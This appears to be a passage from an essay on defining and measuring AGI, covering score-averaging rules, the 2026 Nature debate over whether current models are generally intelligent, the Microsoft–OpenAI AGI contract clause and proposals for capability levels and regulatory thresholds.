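| Geometric mean | 0% | 70% | 0% |
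| Minimum | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The ordinary average ranks the lopsided system above the even one. The other two rules rank the even one higher, even though all three use the same abilities, tests and weights.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets excellence in one ability make up for the absence of another. The alternative is a family of averages,

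M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p)/n]^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as p falls, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p becomes hugely negative. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

A zero on any ability would make M_p zero whenever p is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 instead of 0%. With a floor of 1% the figure would be about 39%, and with a floor of one trillionth about 4%. No memory test could distinguish a millionth of human ability from a trillionth. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to the ordinary average, but the two scales have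 little in common.

The right rule for combining scores depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits the minimum score better than the average they use. They acknowledge that the total could mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

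Developers already work around a model's missing memory by giving it very long inputs to consult, and around its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and his co-authors call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. A person with a bad memory can also work around it by keeping a diary, and an employer may not care. But the diary would fail in a job that required weeks of accumulated experience, and they argue that long inputs would too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining scores among the choices still open even though the underlying theory is fixed.

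### The claim in *Nature*

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California, San Diego, published a comment in *Nature* arguing that current models already have human-level intelligence. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

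One can hold both views, just as one can call some men clearly bald without knowing how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. Chen and his co-authors regard humans as clear cases of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case without it, despite its superhuman arithmetic. They think the best models belong with the humans.

They base this on breadth and depth, since models can handle many subjects and perform about as well as experts in many of them. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that they sort the evidence into three tiers and think current models meet the first two. They add that we judge other people by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads and "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than models now provide. They think anyone who demands more of a machine is biased.

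They answer several objections by pointing to an intelligent person or being with the same supposed defect. To the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. They compare models making things up to people having false memories, and models waiting for instructions to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. The first reply works only for people who already reject Chollet's definition of intelligence, which measures how efficiently a system acquires skill, because the two chess masters would not be equally intelligent under that definition.

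The comparison with baldness is also imperfect, because hair loss varies along roughly one dimension and a machine's abilities vary along many. People disagree about borderline cases of baldness but agree about the clear ones. With GPT-5, someone who cares about mathematics might see a clear case of general intelligence, while someone who needs an assistant with a memory might see a clear failure.

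Asking for more evidence from a machine may not be biased, either. A person who can explain physics can nearly always remember yesterday, because human abilities go together and nearly everyone has the basic ones. A short conversation is therefore good evidence of a person's other abilities but poor evidence of a machine's. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to recognise it, but not if the shopper knows that people have been making convincing imitations.

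Maudlin goes further and denies that intelligence is only behaviour, since a large enough look-up table could type all the same answers. Salvaggio makes the same kind of objection to the comment's functionalism. If having a mind depends on more than what a system does, no record of its behaviour can prove that it has one. More tests would not settle this part of the dispute, because Maudlin and Salvaggio could accept every score and still reject the conclusion.

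Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in the comment, which defines AGI by what humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Its authors point out that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but argues that it would not have AGI by their definition because it could not do everything that humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026) also complains that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and objects more to the comment's question than to its answer.

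Chen and his co-authors call the view that general intelligence does not exist even in humans "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. That reason is odd, since LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, had defended the view on a podcast two months earlier. Kenny Easwaran, another participant in the discussion, identifies setting the view aside as the important step.

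### Facts and standards in the reply

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus (also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*) replied in *Nature* and published a longer version on Marcus's blog. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of confusing test scores with general intelligence and of changing the original meaning of AGI.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors claim that models do well on familiar tests but become unreliable when the situation changes slightly. They cite research on medical models that stayed accurate when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were not using it. The same models became unstable when the questions changed a little. Researchers can check this for any model by rewording questions and removing facts. The reply also describes a comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of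 news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but people became more cautious when the evidence was thin, while the models stayed confident. Researchers can test this too, and newer models may do better.

Other evidence in the reply is less relevant. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms had earned meaningful returns from AI. But firms might be slow to adopt even a generally intelligent system, so low returns are weak evidence about intelligence. The claim that models struggle with long tasks is also out of date, as the rise in METR's time horizons shows.

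The two groups accept several of the same facts but judge them by different standards. Chen and his co-authors agree that present models do not form their own goals, but they don't consider this a serious failing. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors do, because they consider independent pursuit of goals part of the original meaning of AGI. Similarly, nobody in the dispute denies that models have solved some of the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The reply attributes these solutions to rapid search and recombination of known techniques, which would also describe much of human mathematics.

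The reply gets less support from the history of the term than it suggests. It cites Legg and Hutter for the original standard, then objects that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. But Legg and Hutter's measure counts only performance, so the reply can't easily appeal to it while objecting that behaviour is not enough.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Two companies with money at stake cannot leave such a disagreement open, as academics can. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. At the time, a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity controlled OpenAI. The clause excluding AGI meant that if OpenAI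 built a system as momentous as its charter described, no investor would already have a right to it.

According to a 2024 report cited in *A Definition of AGI*, the companies also defined AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and his co-authors object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competitors. If OpenAI halved its prices to match a rival, the same model might no longer meet the definition.

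In October 2025 the companies restructured their partnership and, according to PPC Land, introduced an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* describes Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, revenue sharing and the verification of AGI as still central to the deal. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. But the companies had already begun to use dates as well as the AGI threshold. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would last until 2032 even if AGI came sooner, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

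On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". Willison (2026) compared this with the terms OpenAI (2026) announced two months later. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return no longer has to share revenue from reselling them.

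OpenAI's April statement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, "as far as I can tell". The inference is reasonable, because the payments and the licence now run to fixed dates. But the statement is only a short public announcement, and the contract itself may still contain the definition.

### What a date can and cannot replace

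A made-up example shows why both companies might prefer a fixed date. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $5 billion a year until AGI arrives or 2030 ends, whichever comes first. Declaring AGI three years before the end of 2030 would save OpenAI $15 billion. OpenAI would then have a reason to declare AGI as soon as it plausibly could, Microsoft would have a reason to object, and every impressive new model could restart the argument. A panel could settle the dispute, but both companies would still have to guess its decision when budgeting. With a fixed date, neither company can bring the end of the payments forward or dispute that the date has come. The companies gave "greater predictability" as an advantage of the new terms.

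The companies needed an end point for the payments that both could foresee and check, and AGI was a poor one. But a date cannot serve OpenAI's mission as the clause originally did. If OpenAI built an extraordinarily powerful system in 2028, Microsoft's licence would still cover it. Anyone who thinks such a system should stay out of commercial hands still has to say what kind of system they mean, and the 2032 date doesn't help them do that.

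The change also doesn't prove that AGI has no threshold, because companies avoid contracts that depend on events they cannot verify, even when the events are real. For example, an illness may begin on a particular day, but an insurer would hesitate to make a payment depend on that date.

### Whether AGI would be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's declaration of AGI would have no practical implications for businesses, governments or safety. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and which rapidly affected the war and world politics. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects as rapid. When OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect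 that people who disagree in this way have different uses in mind, and that a model may be much closer to being useful in one field than in another.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns adoption. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. The two expect AI to take decades as well, however capable a model is when it is released. They think its effects will depend on what people build around it, so anyone who defines AGI by those effects can recognise it only in retrospect.

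They apply this to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They think this definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of the system. For example, an AI cannot outperform medical researchers at their whole job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they think people should not and will not do.

People also move to other work when machines take over a task and its price falls. Suppose an AI can do 60% of today's work, measured by value, and competition then cuts the price of that work by 90%. If people buy the same amount of everything, that work's share of the total value falls from 60 out of 100 to 6 out of 46, or 13%. The AI could do most economically valuable work before anyone adopted it but can't afterwards, although it has lost no ability.

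The argument from adoption is convincing about economic growth but less so about harm that requires only one user. *A Definition of AGI* lists several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one able to engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A terrorist group with such a system would not have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, what it can do, from its power, which depends on the access people give it. They argue that people can control AI by limiting its power. Limiting power addresses the fear that AI will seize control better than it addresses the fear of deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm will give the system as much access as possible.

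They also admit they could be wrong about AI that improves itself. If progress in AI research became self-sustaining, it might cause sudden changes even while adoption stayed slow, so they want early warning of it. But they point out that a system could meet a definition of AGI while far from that stage, or reach that stage without meeting the definition.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat promises of AGI and warnings that it will destroy humanity as two forms of the same hype. They argue that both make the technology look more powerful than it is and distract the public from the harm it already does, for instance to workers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies that have promised AGI within a few years have enormous incentives to declare that some system qualifies. Part of those companies' value to investors may depend on it.

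This criticism would be just as strong if AGI had a definite threshold, because a company can exaggerate how close it is to a real goal. It also leaves open whether the warnings are true, since a prediction of disaster may be both useful advertising and correct.

### Levels, and lines drawn in advance

Governments and laboratories have to decide when to test a system more carefully or restrict its use, and they may need a threshold even if nobody can discover one. Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed their levels of AGI partly to give such discussions a common language. The levels above "No AI" are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (the 90th percentile), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and her colleagues rate narrow and general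 systems separately, so a program can be superhuman at one task without being general.

Several levels are better for planning than a single threshold, because less depends on any one announcement. But a general system's rating is the level it reaches on "most" tasks, so the rating can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile in six of ten equally important fields and no better than an unskilled person in the other four. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert, three levels above "No AI", but if it means 80%, the system is only Emerging, one level above "No AI".

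Morris and her colleagues also grade how much independence people give a system, from a simple tool to an autonomous agent, separately from its ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power implies the same separation. With separate grades, a regulator could require stricter safeguards for an Expert system that can spend money and send messages without approval than for the same system when it only answers questions.

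For many decisions, a threshold for one dangerous ability would be more useful than one for any level of generality. A government that worries about engineered pathogens can test whether a system helps people make them, without testing its unrelated abilities. It would still have to choose a threshold score, and a rule that any model scoring above 20% on a particular test needs a licence would be as arbitrary as a speed limit. But developers would know before they trained a model what result would trigger the rule and what they would then have to do. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that comes close to building AGI does not specify a test or a score.
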